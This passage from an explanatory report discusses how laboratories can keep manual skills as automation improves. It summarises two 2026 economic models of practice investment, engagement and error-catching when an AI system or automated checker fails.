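Giving up a skill is hard to reverse, because the people who could teach it may leave and newcomers will never have learned it. The laboratory can limit this risk by filming an expert doing the task, keeping the written method up to date, and reviewing the decision each year. It should also record that it has dropped the skill, so that nobody plans for staff to take over a task they can no longer do.

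People should always keep the skills to stop a dangerous process and store the samples. A laboratory should also keep manual skill where the samples are irreplaceable, time is short and every alternative depends on the system most likely to fail. In the example, this applies to finishing plates. For the cells, freezing a spare stock might be a cheaper alternative, if the laboratory can wait weeks for it to grow again.

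If the example laboratory drops chromatography, the plan falls to 68 hours a year. Two people can keep up both the plate and cell skills, four only the plate skill, and two only the cell skill. Nobody practises more than 11 hours a year. If both systems fail at once, the staff can finish the plate first, because the cells can wait.

### What happens to skill as AI improves

The hours in the example are fixed, but organisations may want to reduce practice as their machines improve. Two economic models from 2026 examine this choice. Both treat practice as an investment made now for a later benefit.

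Singh and colleagues consider a firm over two periods. In each period, an AI system either works, and does the task better than the worker would, or fails, and the worker does the task alone. The firm chooses the level of engagement, meaning how much of the work to route through the worker. More engagement lowers output today but maintains a skill the firm may need later.

The model describes the change in a worker's skill from one period to the next as:

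change in skill = (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here π is the chance that the AI system fails, h is engagement on a scale from 0 to 1, φ is the rate of learning, and γ is the rate at which skill is lost through disuse. The last bracket is the gap between the AI system's performance, α, and the worker's skill, s. Skill stays the same when the middle bracket is zero, at h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ).

Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 in some of their examples. With these values, a worker needs an engagement of 0.57 to keep the same skill if the AI system fails 45% of the time, and 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. Failures give the worker practice, so the firm must involve the worker more when the system is more reliable, which is Bainbridge's argument in mathematical form.

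However, the firm has less incentive to make that investment because the worker is needed less often when the system is more reliable. If workers can't leave, the model predicts that the firm will engage the least skilled workers most, since they have the most to learn and are cheaper to bring up to a useful level. The firm stops once they can serve as a fallback, because more skill would raise wages for little extra benefit.

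The results change when workers can move between two firms that pay the same wage for the same skill. Workers then prefer the job that will build more valuable skill, so each firm can attract them by involving them more in the work. This favours skilled workers who are nearly as good as the AI system, since involving them reduces output only slightly and the labour market rewards their improvement. But a firm that builds skill may lose the people it trained. When workers care little about differences in training, firms involve them no more than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less. In one numerical example, one firm trains its workers fully and the other not at all. The firm that doesn't train earns slightly more per worker, 7.73 compared with 7.47, because it can hire people the other has trained.

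A laboratory with competitors nearby should therefore expect to lose some of its holders, which is one reason to have one more than it needs. It is doubtful that manual practice would help it recruit, since employers may pay well for people who can diagnose faults or plan experiments but little for hand pipetting if robots do most of it.

The model omits several things that matter in a laboratory. It assumes that people learn only by taking part in production, so a firm can't use refreshers or practice samples that leave the real work to the machine. It also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI system keep their skill without practice, which conflicts with the evidence on skill decay. When the system fails, the firm gets the worker's output and has no option of a safe stop. The model also treats skill as a single number and workers as independent of one another, so it can't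 represent two technicians sharing a plate.

In the model by Gan and Gan, staff and an automated checker both provide evidence of errors, and the evidence adds up. When the checker improves, an extra unit of human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker works. An organisation that balances the cost of practice against the cost of errors therefore chooses less practice, even if its managers foresee the loss of skill and it pays for every error itself.

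In the numerical example, staff who had worked with the best checker caught only 21.5% of errors when it first failed. With intensive retraining, they caught 62.6% after five periods and 71.5% after ten, about six percentage points below staff who had worked with the worst checker. The danger is therefore greatest at the start of a failure, when half-treated samples also need attention most urgently.

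Gan and Gan distinguish between minimising expected costs and guaranteeing a minimum standard. An organisation that minimises expected costs gives little weight to a rare failure, however badly its staff would cope. If it must always be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker, it has to keep more skill. In their example, this requirement adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Even then, the organisation's costs are about 0.81 units per period with the best checker, compared with 1.20 with the middle one. A laboratory could likewise use the savings from a better robot to pay for practice hours.

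An organisation also has less reason to maintain its staff's skills when others bear part of the harm from errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that pays for only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% if it paid for all of the harm. A laboratory that analyses samples for clients may have the same incentive to neglect practice unless its contracts make it responsible for samples it loses.

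In the model, staff can also catch more errors in an emergency, without any extra skill, by accepting that they will reject more good work. If the staff with the best checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, more than twice as many. Scientists who have to take over from an AI planner could do the same by holding back every experiment they are unsure about.

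The model uses invented inputs and depends on human skill becoming less useful as the checker improves. That condition can fail under very strict limits on false alarms, where a better checker can make skill more useful over part of the range. The model covers a known type of error and a failure that people have recognised, so it doesn't directly address a drifting pump that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out how teams coordinate, whether people know the current state of the process, and why staff leave. When a laboratory stops at two in the morning, any of these could matter more than how well the technicians spot errors.
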